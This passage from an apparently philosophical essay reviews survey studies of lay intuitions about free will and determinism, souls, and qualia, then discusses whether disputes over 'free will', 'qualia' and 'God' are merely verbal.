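| Could he have chosen not to? | 67% yes | 62% no | 57% no |

In a second study, participants considered a scenario in which genes and upbringing completely cause the values of Fred and Barney, identical twins raised by different adoptive families. Fred keeps a lost wallet containing $1,000, and Barney returns one. Of the participants, 76% said that both acted of their own free will, 60% blamed Fred and 64% praised Barney.

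Van Inwagen's remark about Sally suggests a weakness in the first question. Nobody threatened Jeremy, so participants could say that he acted "of his own free will" without having a view about determinism. The answers about blame don't have this problem. But most participants thought the supercomputer was impossible, and some failed a comprehension question. Nahmias and colleagues conclude only that most people don't find incompatibilism obvious, not that most people are compatibilists.

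In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite result with a more abstract question. They told undergraduates about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Other participants read about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns his wife and three children to death to be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotion leads people to blame Bill. But in 2014 Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined the results of many such studies and found that emotion made little difference.

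Many participants also seem to have misread determinism. Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that people who gave incompatibilist answers had often taken it to mean that people's beliefs, desires and decisions make no difference to what they do, which is closer to fatalism. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, including Nichols, found that many people who gave compatibilist answers had instead assumed that the future in the story was still open. If both groups misunderstood determinism, their answers are weak evidence of whether people think it rules out free will.

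In 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. They distinguished between having alternatives and being the ultimate source of one's action, either of which determinism might take away. Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible whichever was missing. Being the source of the act increased judgements of freedom and blame among Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East, but mattered much less to Asian participants. Across cultures, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will. Incompatibilists may take this as a sign that careful thought reveals a conflict, but reflective people could also share a mistake.

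### Surveys about souls and sensations

Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Piercing the Smoke Screen*, tested the idea that Christianity encourages people to think of free will as undetermined and as something that belongs to a soul. They surveyed 190 and then 188 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Participants chose between two statements that defined free will by something very like could₁ or could₂. Between 68% and 80% of each sample chose the second, incompatibilist statement, on which people could choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice had been the same. (The text and the tables disagree about the exact figures.)

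About 80% of participants believed in free will and about 75% in dualism. The two beliefs were modestly correlated (0.40 and 0.29). People who chose the compatibilist statement were, if anything, more dualist than the others. In the second study, they averaged 5.24 on a seven-point scale of dualism, compared with 4.67 for the others.

Christians scored about 5.6 on that scale in both studies, and atheists about 3.6, but Christians were not consistently more incompatibilist. In the first study, 58 of 95 Christians (61%) chose the incompatibilist statement, compared with 70 of 92 other participants (76%), although Murray and colleagues write that Christians were more incompatibilist. The second study found no significant difference between religious groups. So determinism and the loss of the soul seem to be separate worries, and someone who stops worrying about determinism may still think that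 a purely physical person couldn't be free. The samples were probably less religious than the American public.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published the best-known survey on qualia in 2010. They described a simple robot that picks up a red box and, in another version, receives an electric shock. Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Philosophers class seeing red and feeling pain together as states with a felt quality. Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people don't have the concept of such states, and that they group mental states partly by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant.

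The result may depend on the word "see". People say that an automatic door sees them coming when they mean only that it detects them. Someone who uses the word this way about a robot might still understand at once what a philosopher means by the look of red. Even so, the survey is evidence against the assumption that qualia, under that description, are part of everyone's common sense.

### What counts as equivocation

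The accusation that compatibilists change the meaning of "free will" is a claim about usage, which surveys can test. So far, surveys suggest the accusation is fair for some listeners and not for others. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues remark in a later paper that lay opinion would be irrelevant if "free will" were a purely technical term, like "validity" in logic. Philosophers consult lay opinion because they want a theory that bears on ordinary beliefs about responsibility.

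Surveys can't show whether Jeremy deserves blame, because 83% of the students could be wrong. They also can't show by themselves that an argument equivocates. A philosopher can define "free" oddly without equivocating, as long as she keeps to her definition. But she equivocates if she then tells a reader to stop worrying about his freedom when he was worried about something else.

### Free will, qualia and God without the words

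A compatibilist and an incompatibilist who stop using the term "free will" may still disagree about whether anyone in a deterministic world deserves blame. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagreed in this way. He thinks J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, by contrast, largely agree about responsibility and differ over whether to call what remains "free will". A compatibilist therefore keeps the subject if she claims that people deserve blame in her opponent's sense, but she then has to defend that claim against arguments like Pereboom's. If she justifies blame only by deterrence and moral education, she has changed the subject for anyone who was asking whether people deserve it.

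"Qualia" is harder to ban in Chalmers's test, because the ban must also cover "feeling", "experience" and "what it is like". A dualist and a physicalist can still disagree about whether the physical facts determine all the other facts, so their dispute is not merely verbal. But a physicalist who identifies qualia with brain states and an illusionist may agree about every event in the brain and every word people say. The test can't settle whether they disagree only about a word or have a real disagreement that they no longer have the words to state.

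"Qualia", like "phlogiston", is a theorist's word, and most people would lose nothing they recognise if physicalists gave up qualia in the strong sense. "Pain" is more like "heat", since people could point to examples before they had any theory. But scientists could separate heat from the way it feels, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with pain. So a physicalist who has explained everything pain does still has to show that she has explained why it hurts.

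Without the word "God", Baker still says that an immaterial being can raise the dead, and an atheist still denies it, so Baker has kept the subject. Someone who uses "God" to mean human ideals or nature says only that people have ideals or that nature exists, and the atheist agrees. Her dispute with the atheist is verbal, but she disagrees with a traditional believer about more than words, even if they recite the same creed.

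"God" refers to something only if some of the traditional description is true of it, unlike "whale", which kept its meaning when people learned that whales aren't fish. Someone who redefines "God" might appeal to the causal-historical account and say that the word refers to whatever the first believers encountered, however mistaken they were about it. But if all their visions came from epilepsy, hardly anyone would conclude that God exists and is a brain disorder. Few believers would give up a God who can hear them pray, though many would give up the throne and the beard.
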